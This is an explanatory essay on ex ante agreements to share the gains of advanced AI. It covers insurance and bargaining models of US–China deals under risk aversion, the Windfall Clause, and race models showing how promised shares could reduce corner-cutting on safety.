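# Agreements to share the gains of advanced AI, made before anyone knows who will control it

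## What an ex ante sharing agreement is

An ex ante sharing agreement is a commitment by companies or states to divide the future gains from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), made before anyone knows which of them will hold those gains. It resembles insurance. Suppose a $300,000 house has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down after a lightning strike this year, which makes the average loss $300. The owner could not easily bear the full loss and will gladly pay $400 to insure against it. An insurer with many thousands of such customers will gladly accept. Once the house has burned down, the two can no longer make a deal, because the loss is certain and no premium below $300,000 would cover it.

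The lightning comparison comes from *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can do.) If the United States and China each think they might come out of that transition with almost everything or almost nothing, each can agree to give up part of its gains if it wins in return for a guaranteed share if it loses. They would need to agree beforehand, because a side that has already won has nothing to insure against. The closest match is mutual insurance, in which members pay into a common pot instead of passing the risk to an outside company.

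A sharing agreement might protect a cautious party in ways that owning a little of everything cannot. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) gives several reasons why such diversification may fall short. Private companies and secretive start-ups do not sell shares to everyone. A country with most of its economy in one industry cannot quickly move into another. By the time a new kind of asset is plainly valuable, much of the growth may already have gone to its early owners. Military power is even harder to diversify.

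### The basic terms

*Ex ante* means before the outcome is known, and *ex post* means after it. Two friends who agree before a lottery draw to split any winnings have made an ex ante deal, whereas a winner who decides after the draw to give a friend half the money is making a gift. A deal can also look different ex ante and ex post. A homeowner whose house never burns down has, ex post, paid insurance premiums for nothing, but was still right to pay them ex ante. Under an AI sharing agreement, the party that wins control will be in a similar position, because it will have to share gains it could otherwise have kept.

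*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky drew this comparison in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), while setting priorities for a philanthropic funder, and meant the term to include more than AGI. The definition is loose enough to do considerable harm in a contract, though this matters little in conversation. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would mean in practice.

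A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so large that its holder could take control of nearly all future resources against any opposition. Transformative AI need not give anyone such a lead. It might make many countries and companies rich at once, or make one company enormously profitable while leaving it subject to courts and taxes. Agreements between companies and the public mostly deal with the possibility of enormous profits, while agreements between great powers mainly deal with the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage.

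*Risk aversion* is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average, such as $50 in hand over a coin toss for $100 or nothing. A person's *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount they value exactly as much as the gamble. If they would swap the coin toss for $40 but not for $39, their certainty equivalent is $40, and the $10 gap between that and the average leaves room for a bargain. The same attitude can apply to power. Bostrom and colleagues observe that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none.

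The insurance argument depends heavily on risk aversion. Forethought assumes that the United States and China are both risk-averse about their share of future resources. A government that cared only about coming first would get nothing it wanted from an even split, however uncertain the race.

An ex ante sharing agreement is about who gets what part of the total gains from advanced AI. Uncertainty about AI allows other bargains too. Forethought considers deals about how large the total will be, which resemble a farmer selling next summer's wheat at a price fixed today, and deals that depend on which moral theory proves correct.

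### Two early statements of principle

The idea predates today's AI products. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" for AI that greatly exceeds human ability in all areas. It holds that people should develop such AI solely for the good of humankind, guided by "widely shared ethical ideals". Bostrom intended this as a moral norm that researchers and companies could adopt early, without a treaty, so that it had time to become established before anyone had a reason to resent it.

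Two of the book's examples are sharing agreements in outline. A company could distribute its profits as usual up to some very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and give everything above that to all of humanity. States could agree that if any one state's output ever passed, say, 90% of the world's, the excess would be divided equally among everyone. Bostrom thought such a promise would cost a company almost nothing, since any given company was so unlikely to reach the ceiling, but would still be a valuable guarantee to everyone else, to the extent they could trust it. He offered the vague wording as a starting point for others to turn into specific requirements that outsiders could check.

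Three years later, a conference at Asilomar in California produced the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which the non-profit Future of Life Institute coordinated and published. Principle 14, Shared Benefit, is that "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." Under Principle 15, the prosperity AI creates should reach all of humanity. Principle 23 follows Bostrom's wording closely, with the addition that the benefit should not go to "one state or organization".

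In an interview for *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene interpreted the Shared Benefit principle as a declaration by its signatories, made "in advance, before we know who really has it", that advanced AI is not a private good. The principle's text doesn't mention timing. In Greene's reading, the signatories are telling whichever person, company or nation gets advanced AI first, "It's not yours." Otherwise, he said, perhaps the greatest power humans ever develop would belong to whoever reaches it first.

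Others whom Conn interviewed liked the sentiment but worried about the wording. John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, wanted the principle to apply regardless of what a person or country could afford. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought that a rule about benefiting as many people as possible might, if taken literally, excuse serious harm to a few. Both concerns were about who is owed what, which the one-sentence principle doesn't specify.

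### What an agreement has to specify

To turn the sentiment into an agreement that a party could keep or break, its drafters have to decide whom it binds, what those parties must share, what triggers the sharing, who receives the gains, and who enforces the agreement.

The agreement binds its *signatories*, the companies, states or people that have made the commitment. They may or may not include the *controller*, whoever in fact decides how advanced AI and its proceeds are used. If a company signs and a government then takes over its laboratory, the signatory is no longer the controller. Drafters also have to decide who else a signature binds. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the most detailed design for a company's promise, proposes covering a signatory's subsidiaries and sister companies, since otherwise the signatory could book its profits in a related company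 that never signed.

The parties could share profits, company stock, the technology itself, physical resources or a say in decisions. A country that receives a tenth of another's AI profits every year becomes richer but gains no control over what the AI does. Bostrom and colleagues therefore treat power separately from wealth, and want people to keep some guaranteed power or inalienable rights over their own lives.

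The size of the promised share may matter less than it seems, at least for money. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, about six doublings, 5% of it would pay every person alive $40,000 a year. They argue that if a state were extremely rich, the difference between giving nothing and giving 0.1% could be crucial to the rest of the world, while the difference between 1% and 10% might hardly matter. This holds for food, housing and medicine, where extra money does less and less good, but not for influence when rivals each want more than the other.

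The trigger is the event that makes the promised payments due. A fixed level of profit is a simple trigger, but a profit that looks astonishing today might look modest in a far larger economy. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore measure a company's profits against gross world product, the total output of all countries. They take 1% of it in a year as a rough mark of a *windfall*, a profit so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce it. A drafter could also borrow an economic test for AGI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists two that people have proposed, $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10%, though these would be met at very different times. A decisive strategic advantage would not be a sensible trigger, because the agreement would come into force just as its strongest party stopped needing it.

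The two rationales for sharing the gains imply different recipients. Under the insurance rationale, two powers that each give up a chance at everything share with each other, and a third country that had no chance of winning is left out because it has nothing to trade. Bostrom and colleagues give a reason to include it anyway. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the danger if superintelligence went wrong, so fairness requires that she share the benefit if it goes well. An agreement based on this second rationale must also specify whether each state or each person gets an equal amount, and whether poorer countries should get more, or get it sooner. O'Keefe and colleagues leave these questions open.

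Enforcement depends on who has signed. A company that breaks a contract can be taken to court, and O'Keefe and colleagues propose making the body that distributes the money a party to the contract. No court can compel a great power to comply. Forethought's suggestions for agreements between great powers include mutual inspection, retaliation against small breaches before they become large ones, and AI systems, so far untried, that each side builds to hold itself to the terms.

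Four examples fill in the blanks differently. The Shared Benefit principle binds no one in particular, covers benefit in general for as many people as possible, has no trigger and relies on conscience for enforcement. Under the Windfall Clause, a company that signs would owe a set part of its profits above a threshold, to be used for the good of humanity, and a court could enforce the obligation. A treaty of the kind Forethought describes would bind the United States and China to a fixed division of future resources, whichever of them pulled ahead, with automated monitoring that both had agreed to install. A *public wealth fund*, a publicly owned fund that holds shares and pays the returns to citizens or spends them on public purposes, could receive a stake in every large AI company from a date set in law, and the state would enforce the transfer.

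The fund fits less easily in this group because it doesn't require the companies' agreement. It belongs if legislators act before they know which companies will matter, since the timing is then the same. O'Keefe and colleagues also outline a similar but voluntary arrangement, in which a company promises to issue new shares to a non-profit body once its profits or market value pass a certain level. Each new share dilutes the old ones, so the existing shareholders bear the cost.

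### Six views

People who take the idea seriously disagree about what to do with it. Some want rivals to agree early to share the gains, while each still has a real chance of losing. Others value such agreements mainly for safety, because a competitor sure of some share has less reason to cut corners to come first. Supporters of the Windfall Clause hold that companies can bind themselves now, by contract, without waiting for governments. Still others want legislatures to take the public's share by law, regardless of what companies have promised. A more cautious position, which Forethought describes as widely held, is that any large and lasting division should wait until people understand the new world better and have had time to reflect on what they want from it. The most pessimistic view is that no promise will bind the winner. Economists call this a *commitment problem*, in which a deal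 that all the parties prefer today fails because one of them will later have both the power and the motive to break it.

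## Rivals should agree to share while the odds are open

Forethought's March 2026 paper quantifies the insurance argument with a small model that estimates how much a guaranteed share would be worth to the United States and China, and how that value changes over time. The model assumes that the winner would honour the deal.

### What the gamble is worth

Forethought supposes that each of two countries now controls 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both countries know this and agree on the odds, which at first are even.

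The model also requires a utility function, which measures how much each country values having more resources. Forethought uses the base-10 logarithm of resources, which rises by one each time resources grow tenfold, so 1 unit has a utility of 0, 100 units have a utility of 2, and 10,000 units have a utility of 4. A country with an even chance of getting 10,000 units or 1 unit has an expected utility of 2, the same as if it were sure of getting 100 units, which is called its certainty equivalent. An even split would give it 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

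In the model, the gamble is still better for each country than the 10 units it has today. Neither therefore has a reason to give up on advanced AI, though they do have reason to settle who gets what beforehand.

The same steps work for any odds. Let p be the probability that the United States wins. Its average utility from racing is 4p, because it gets 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the sure amount with that utility is 10^(4p) units. China wins with probability 1 − p, so its certainty equivalent is 10^(4(1−p)). Each country will accept any deal that gives it more than its own figure. The surplus from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after both have received their certainty equivalents:

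Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p))

| Chance that the US wins | US certainty equivalent | China's certainty equivalent | Surplus | Surplus as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 8.8% |

At even odds, the two countries could agree on any division between 1–99 and 99–1. Each would even prefer taking 500 units, with the other 9,000 going to the rest of the world, to racing, though nothing in the model would make them so generous. When the United States is 99% likely to win, it will insist on at least 91% of the total, and China would settle for about 0.01%. Some deal exists at any odds short of certainty, but it becomes more lopsided as one side becomes more likely to win.

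An even split works over a narrower range. The logarithm of 5,000 is about 3.7, so the United States prefers an even split to racing as long as 4p is below 3.7, meaning its chance of winning is below about 92%. By the same calculation, China prefers an even split as long as the American chance is above about 8%. Within that range, a 50–50 deal would leave both sides better off by their own reckoning, and it is probably the easiest deal to explain to two suspicious publics.

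The comparison with insurance is older than this model. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) describes factions with different values racing to build the first AGI, and argues that risk-averse factions would gain from a compromise, as people do from buying insurance. Tomasik credits the researcher Carl Shulman with pointing out how much risk aversion helps cooperation.

### What waiting costs

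In Forethought's model, putting off a deal until the odds are clearer is a mistake from any starting point.

If both countries reason well from the same evidence, today's odds are their best forecast of tomorrow's. If they expected the American chance of winning to rise from 80% to 85% by next year, they would already put it at 85%. News will still move the odds, but the rises and falls cancel out on average. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.

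However, news that widens the favorite's lead shrinks the surplus by more than news that narrows the lead raises it. Suppose the United States is 80% likely to win, which makes the surplus 8,409 units. A Chinese success that lowered the American chance to 70% would raise the surplus to 9,353, a gain of 944. An American success that raised it to 90% would cut the surplus to 6,016, a loss of 2,392. If the two are equally likely, the average surplus after the news is 7,685, or 724 less than before.

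The same thing happens at all odds because the surplus is concave in p, meaning that its graph bends downwards along its whole length. Its second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, is

−16 (ln 10)² × [10^(4p) + 10^(4(1−p))]

which is negative for every value of p. A theorem known as Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function over uncertain values is never more than its value at their average. The average value of tomorrow's p is today's p, so tomorrow's surplus cannot on average exceed today's. The two are equal only if no news arrives in between. A quiet month costs nothing, whereas a month with a breakthrough in it could cost a lot.

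The fall in surplus overstates what the countries lose by waiting, though, if they would still make a deal later. A later deal would divide the same 10,000 units, and part of the surplus disappears only because the leader's alternative to a deal has become more attractive. The real loss from waiting is each country's insurance against ending up in the weaker bargaining position.

Suppose the countries start at even odds and wait for news that will make one of them a 90% favourite. If they then divide the surplus equally, the favourite gets 6,989 units and the other gets 3,011. Before the news, each country has an even chance of either amount, which with logarithmic utility is worth the same as a guaranteed 4,587. An immediate deal would have given each country 5,000, so waiting leaves each about 8% worse off.

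The loss is larger if the later bargain is more unequal. Tomasik suggests dividing the proceeds of a compromise by a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains in utility. Under this rule the favourite would get about 8,850 units and the other 1,150. An even chance of those two amounts is worth about 3,190, which is 36% less than 5,000. If talks broke down after the news, each country would be back with its original gamble, worth 100. On these numbers, by far the greatest danger of waiting is that the deal never happens.

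However far the odds have already moved, there is still some case for a deal unless the outcome is certain. The model leaves out what the countries might learn about their own values by waiting, which is the main reason others give for delay.

### Who has a reason to hold out

Forethought finds that if the two sides will always divide the surplus equally, the country that is behind should want to settle quickly rather than wait in the hope that its luck will change. The leader may gain by waiting.

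Suppose again that the United States has an 80% chance of controlling advanced AI. An equal division of the surplus today would give it 5,789 units and China 4,211. If it waits for news that will move its chance to 70% or 90%, it will get either 5,308 or 6,989 units, a gamble worth as much to it as a guaranteed 6,091. Waiting is worth only 3,759 to China.

China can solve this by offering the United States more to agree early. If it offers 6,100 units today and keeps 3,900, the United States does slightly better than it would by waiting, and China does clearly better. Forethought's general argument for such a side payment relies on the Coase theorem, the idea that parties who can bargain freely will reach an arrangement that leaves nothing of value unclaimed. Waiting destroys some of a deal's value, so the trailing side can always offer the leader enough of what an early deal saves to make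 it agree.

The leader's incentive to hold out also depends on how the two sides bargain. Under Nash's rule, the United States would get about 7,850 units today, while waiting to bargain until after the news would be worth about 7,800, so even the leader would prefer to settle at once.

Real negotiators may calculate differently. Tomasik, whose cause of reducing wild animal suffering has few supporters, would not want to compromise early for too little, because he expects the movement to grow. He compares this to a start-up deciding whether to accept a buyout. Groupon, the discount-voucher company, turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value was lower than that. In Forethought's model, the odds already reflect any growth that both sides expect, so a party gains by holding out for growth only if it knows something its rival does not.

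### The veil of ignorance

Early deals might also be fairer than late ones. In one thought experiment, people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they will have in it. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if such people maximise their expected utility, they will choose the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The philosopher John Rawls argued in 1971 that they would be more cautious and choose the arrangement that is best for whoever ends up worst off.

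Two countries with even odds are in a somewhat similar position. In Forethought's example, Harsanyi's and Rawls's choosers would both favour an even split, which gives the highest sum of the two logarithms and makes the smaller share as large as possible. Once the odds reach 99 to 1, the deals that the United States would accept leave China less than 9% of the total, and neither chooser would pick any of them. The outcome then depends mainly on who could do without a deal. Forethought sees this as another reason to act early, besides the shrinking surplus.

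The analogy is far from exact. Countries know who they are and roughly how strong they are, so the veil is partial at best, and they learn more about their relative strength with every published benchmark. Tomasik observes that a compromise between rivals necessarily gives more to whoever has more power, however strongly people feel that everyone deserves an equal say. It is also contested whether Harsanyi's result supports adding up welfare if one person's utility cannot be compared with another's.

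A more practical difficulty is that not knowing who will win gives the parties a reason to be fair only to each other. Two front-runners could agree to share fairly between themselves and still treat everyone else as a single winner would have.

Forethought gives outsiders reasons to want the bargain anyway. A single autocrat could impose narrow values on everyone and leave them nowhere else to go. With even two systems, people could compare them, and the systems could compete and trade. Someone unsure which values are right might also prefer to divide the future among several sets of values rather than stake all of it on one. These reasons to prefer two powers to one would be weaker if both were likely to use their shares badly.

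### How much risk aversion the case needs

The surplus of 98% depends on logarithmic utility, under which going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A country with a larger appetite for resources might have square-root utility, under which 1 unit has a utility of 1 and 10,000 units have a utility of 100. For such a country, the gamble at even odds has an average utility of 50.5, so its certainty equivalent is 50.5 squared, or about 2,550 units. Two of them need about 5,100 units between them, which leaves a surplus of 49%. With linear utility, under which twice the resources are twice as good, a half chance of everything is as good as half of everything for sure, so there is no surplus.

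| Utility | Surplus at even odds | Surplus when one side is 90% likely to win | Even split suits both when p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 98% | 60% | 8% and 92% |
| Square root | 49% | 18% | 30% and 70% |
| Linear | None | None | Nowhere (at 50% both are indifferent) |

A surplus of 49% is still very large. But with square-root utility, a 50–50 deal works over a range of odds less than half as wide. This strengthens the case for agreeing quickly but makes the case for an even split much more fragile.

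The size of the surplus also depends on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept 1,000 units instead of 1, the gamble at even odds would be worth 3,162 units to each country with logarithmic utility, and the surplus would fall from 98% to about 43% of the larger total. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that even today's leaders in AI should expect to lose from an uncoordinated race, since they cannot be sure that greater resources will keep them ahead. But it warns that the winner may not take all if several actors reach advanced AI at about the same time, or if spying and independent discovery make the technology impossible to monopolise. A deal would then still help a risk-averse country, but it would protect it against a smaller loss.

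If utility is roughly logarithmic in wealth, rivals have less reason to fight over shares when the total may grow enormously. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* considers two parties who start with equal shares of a total. If the total grows by 50%, a party gains more than twice as much utility from ending up with 90% of it as from ending up with half. If the total grows a thousandfold, taking 90% instead of half increases a party's gain in utility by less than a tenth, because half already makes each party a thousand times richer. Fighting for the larger share would be foolish if it put the growth at risk.

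Logarithmic utility may even exaggerate how much people want more money once they are rich. The essay points out that most people would be far keener to double an income of $100,000 than to receive $200 million instead of $100 million, although both steps add the same logarithmic utility. But people also want status and power over others, and growth does less to satisfy these wants.

### When both sides expect to win

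The model assumes that the two countries agree on the odds. If each overrates its own chances, their estimates add up to more than 100%, and each demands more than its real chance justifies.

With logarithmic utility, the two countries can make large mistakes of this kind and still agree. Each wants at least 631 of the 10,000 units if both put their own chance of winning at 70%, and at least 3,981 if both put it at 90%. Once both put it above about 92.5%, each wants more than 5,000 units, and no division can satisfy both. If the United States were 95% sure of winning, it would want 6,310 units, which would leave enough for a China that was 80% sure and wanted 1,585, but not for one that was 90% sure and wanted 3,981.

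With square-root utility, two countries that each put their own chance of winning at 70% would together need at least 9,884 of the 10,000 units to accept a deal, which leaves almost no room for one. Slightly more confidence would make a deal impossible. With linear utility, any shared overconfidence would make it impossible.

Tomasik gives this as one reason rivals so often fight. Two evenly matched bull seals could split a harem of 100 cows without injury, but he suggests that judging the odds accurately may be harder than fighting to find out, and each animal has a motive to look stronger than it is. He cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that two states with perfect information should always prefer negotiating a settlement close to each side's chance of winning over going to war. States do not have perfect information, and advanced AI is especially hard to estimate.

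In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The officials were especially prone to believe false statements, a bias that the study connects with "mutual optimism" in war, where both sides overestimate their chances of winning.

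If a government were that overconfident about AI, it might feel 90% sure of winning when its real chance was closer to 57%. Two such governments could still agree on a division under logarithmic utility, but not under square-root utility.

The officials were giving quick answers to survey questions, mostly about current facts, and they would presumably give more thought to a decision about the future of AI. An earlier analysis of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government intelligence office found too little confidence rather than too much. No one knows whether the results hold for Chinese officials. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence, so a shared exercise in estimating the odds would be an easy first step towards a deal.

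### Whether states, leaders and companies are risk-averse

A country's citizens are probably risk-averse about stakes this large, though they will not be the ones negotiating. They could have much of what they want, such as health, comfort and safety from foreign rule, with a modest fraction of the resources in Forethought's example, and they would lose most of it if a hostile rival took everything.

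Evidence on whether politicians would want this kind of insurance is mixed. The University of Mannheim's *How Politicians Really Decide* describes an anonymous experiment with 423 members of Germany's federal and state parliaments, in which preventing the worst outcome often mattered more to them than getting the largest expected benefit. A politician who thinks that way would have reason to accept a sharing agreement as insurance against losing. Yet German legislators also report more willingness to take risks than ordinary citizens do, including with money, perhaps because a career that depends on winning elections attracts people who like risk. Neither result involves stakes remotely like these, and neither is much evidence about the leaders of a one-party state.

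The case is weaker for companies. An investor who owns shares in all the leading AI companies already has some insurance against any one of them losing, and has little reason to want their managers to buy more. A founder whose fortune is in a single company has more to insure, but money may not make up for failing to build the technology first. Tomasik points out that insurers can take on other people's risks because they are close to indifferent about gains and losses of a few million dollars.

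A deal needs only one risk-averse party, as Tomasik also notes. Suppose the odds are even and one side has linear utility while the other has logarithmic utility. The linear side would need just over 5,000 units to agree, the logarithmic side would accept as little as 100, and the surplus is again about 49%. The side that fears losing accepts less than half in exchange for a guaranteed share. A company that cared little about risk could in principle insure a worried government in this way, but only if the government could give the company something in the cases where the company lost.

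### Values that scale with resources

Some parties may want resources without limit. Someone who thinks the best future contains as many happy lives as possible might always regard twice the resources as twice as good. Two such rivals who disagreed completely about how to use the resources would gain nothing from an early split. In Tomasik's example, one party wants only paperclips, the other wants only staples, and the first is twice as likely to win. Both are indifferent between racing and a guaranteed split of two-thirds to one-third. Someone for whom value grew faster than resources would prefer to race. If doubling the matter in a brain made the brain four times as valuable, a guaranteed half of the matter would be worth a quarter of the whole, while an even chance of getting all of it would be worth half.

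Rivals rarely disagree completely, though, and when they care about different things they can gain from a deal without being risk-averse. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, racing against animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each group has an even chance of winning, and the outcome is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser. If the welfarists removed mostly the insects that the ecologists cared least about and kept some of every species, each group might get an outcome worth 60 for certain, compared with an average of 50 from the race. A similar trade is possible when one party needs planets for their metal and the other needs stars for their energy.

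Forethought's two other kinds of early deal also use differences between the parties. In deals about the size of the total, one party takes on another's risk. Suppose Annie, who has linear utility, and Bob, who has logarithmic utility, have even odds of receiving 100 units each or 10 units each. If Bob promises Annie 30 units in the good case and she promises him 8 in the bad one, her average rises from 55 to 66, and the certainty equivalent of his prospects rises from 31.6 to 35.5. The last kind of deal depends on which moral view turns out to be right, perhaps with an AI system that both parties trust as judge. Ava thinks a certain moral theory has a 10% chance of being correct, and that resources would do 100 times as much good if it is. Ben values resources equally either way. If each has 50 units, Ben can promise Ava all of his if the theory is correct, in return for 6 of hers if it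 isn't. This raises his average from 50 to 50.4 and nearly doubles the good she expects to do. She cannot do much better with Ben alone, because he has only 50 units to sell.

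## Sharing the prize makes the race safer

An agreement to share could also make competitors less likely to skip safety tests. If the winner takes everything, a team that is slightly behind has a reason to skip tests, and the leader then has to skip some of its own to stay in front. If each is sure of a good share whoever wins, both can take the time to be careful.

### A race in which caution costs speed

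Most work on this idea builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

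µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 1, the most capable possible team leads the least capable by as much as a team gains from dropping every precaution.

The last parameter is *enmity* (e), or how much a team minds a rival's success. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

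The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the leader's lead over the second team, d. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the second team has to lower its own safety to just below s − d. Winning that way is worth s − d to it, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when

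s = d / e

which is the safest the leader can be without tempting the second team to overtake. If d is larger than e, the leader can be completely safe.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and enmity of 0.25, its safety level is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. The rival could still win by dropping its own safety level to 0.6, but its expected payoff would then be 0.6, the same as the 0.75 × 0.8 it gets by letting the leader win.

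Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have, with µ at 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Two teams, capabilities unknown | Two teams, capabilities public | Five teams, capabilities unknown | Five teams, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% | 60% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 23% | 20% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and extra teams usually increase it. But extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

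The race is more dangerous when teams know more about the competition. It is safest when they do not know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in AI, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. However, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that revealing rivals' capabilities can make a race more or less dangerous, because states may learn either that they are close or that they are far apart. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

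### How a rival's share changes the sums

Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. A promise to share the prize affects a team's choices in the same way, even if the teams still dislike each other.

Suppose enmity is 1 and the winner has promised the other team a fraction r of the prize. The second team now compares (1 − r)(s − d) from overtaking with rs from staying behind. The leader's safety level becomes

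s = d(1 − r) / (1 − 2r)

With a lead of 0.2 and nothing shared, the chance of disaster is 80%. Sharing 10% of the prize lowers it only to 77.5%, and sharing 25% lowers it to 70%. It falls to 40% when 40% is shared, and to zero at about 44%. Most of the reduction comes as the split gets close to even. Sharing 1% or even 10% might help the world's poor, but it would have little effect on whether a rival cuts corners.

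These figures assume linear utility. A 10% share would cut the chance of disaster from 80% to about 17% if we instead use the logarithmic utility and the stakes in Forethought's example, and count disaster as no worse than losing everything. So the share needed to make the race safer depends heavily on whether the rivals would be content with part of the prize.

### When companies would gain by signing

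Under a Windfall Clause, the winner gives money to good causes, not to its competitors. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a promise to the race model. They introduced t, the share of the prize that the winner must donate, and w, the "donation enmity", which measures how much companies mind the money going to those causes. If w is 0, a company values a donated dollar as much as a dollar kept, and if w is 1, it considers the donation as bad as a disaster.

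The clause makes the prize less valuable to the winner and narrows the gap between winning and losing. The companies then behave as if their enmity were

e × (1 − t) / (1 − tw)

If two companies have an enmity of 0.5 and one has a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level without a clause is 0.4, so its expected payoff is 0.4 and its rival's is 0.2. If w is 0.4 and the companies pledge 71% of the prize, their effective enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader can be completely safe. Its payoff rises to 0.71 and its rival's to 0.57. The leader is better off despite giving away most of its prize, because it no longer has a 60% chance of destroying all of it.

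Bova and colleagues mainly consider companies that sign before they know their own strength. In their central case, with two companies, a µ of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give each company an average payoff of 0.58 without a clause. If both pledge the entire prize, neither has a reason to hurry, so disaster becomes impossible and each gets 1 − w. Both gain if w is below 0.42, which means they need to like the chosen causes only slightly better than they like each other.

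Greater danger makes companies more willing to sign, because what they give up is worth less. With five companies instead of two, the average payoff without a clause falls to 0.33, and all five gain from a full pledge as long as w is below 0.67. They would sign even if they preferred a rival winning to the money going to the chosen causes.

Bova and colleagues make the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that companies can't benefit from a safer race without promising anything. But a single refusal would cancel everyone's promise.

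Bova and colleagues find that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's strength. When w is 0.5 or less, some clause always benefits a leader that would otherwise cut corners on safety, and the leader can often secure complete safety by pledging only part of the prize. If it had pledged the whole prize, it might want to renegotiate, but they argue that it would still prefer that pledge to no clause.

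This is true of close races, but by the same formulas, a company with a large enough lead can be completely safe without the clause, which then only costs it money. In the central case, the lead is that large 56% of the time. If w is 0.4 and the companies pledge everything, the leader will regret signing whenever its lead is above 0.3, which happens 72% of the time. With five companies, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, it would regret signing only about 1% of the time. The promise is therefore most secure in a desperate race between equals and least secure when one company is clearly winning. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

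### Deploying at an expected loss

In the models so far, a competitor decides how careful to be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) instead considers when a competitor will deploy. It describes a "suicide region" in which two rational rivals each deploy an AI even though they expect to lose by doing so.

Deploying costs I. With probability q the AI is safe and produces value V, of which the follower receives a fraction r. With probability 1 − q it causes a catastrophe that costs each side D. The payoffs are:

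Leader: (1 − r)qV − (1 − q)D − I

Follower: rqV − (1 − q)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines, so a side choosing only between leading and following can ignore it and will want to go first whenever V is above the *preemption threshold*, I / ((1 − 2r)q). But deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above the *survival threshold*, (I + (1 − q)D) / ((1 − r)q), which rises with D. The suicide region is the range of V between the two thresholds.

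Suppose I = 10, D = 100, q = 1/2 and the follower gets nothing. The preemption threshold is then 20 and the survival threshold is 120. If the AI is worth 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50, so each side rushes to deploy first and take the smaller loss. Doubling D raises the survival threshold to 220 but leaves the preemption threshold at 20, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of values at which the rivals deploy against their own interests.

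Sharing the prize raises both thresholds, but at different rates:

| Follower's share | Each side wants to go first above | Deploying pays in itself above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 120 |
| 25% | 40 | 160 |
| 40% | 100 | 200 |
| 45.5% | 220 | 220 |
| 50% | Never | 240 |

A quarter share moves the suicide region upwards without narrowing it. The region closes at a share of about 45%, and this threshold approaches a half as D grows. With an equal split, being first brings no advantage at any value of V, because the leader gets the same amount as the follower but also pays I.

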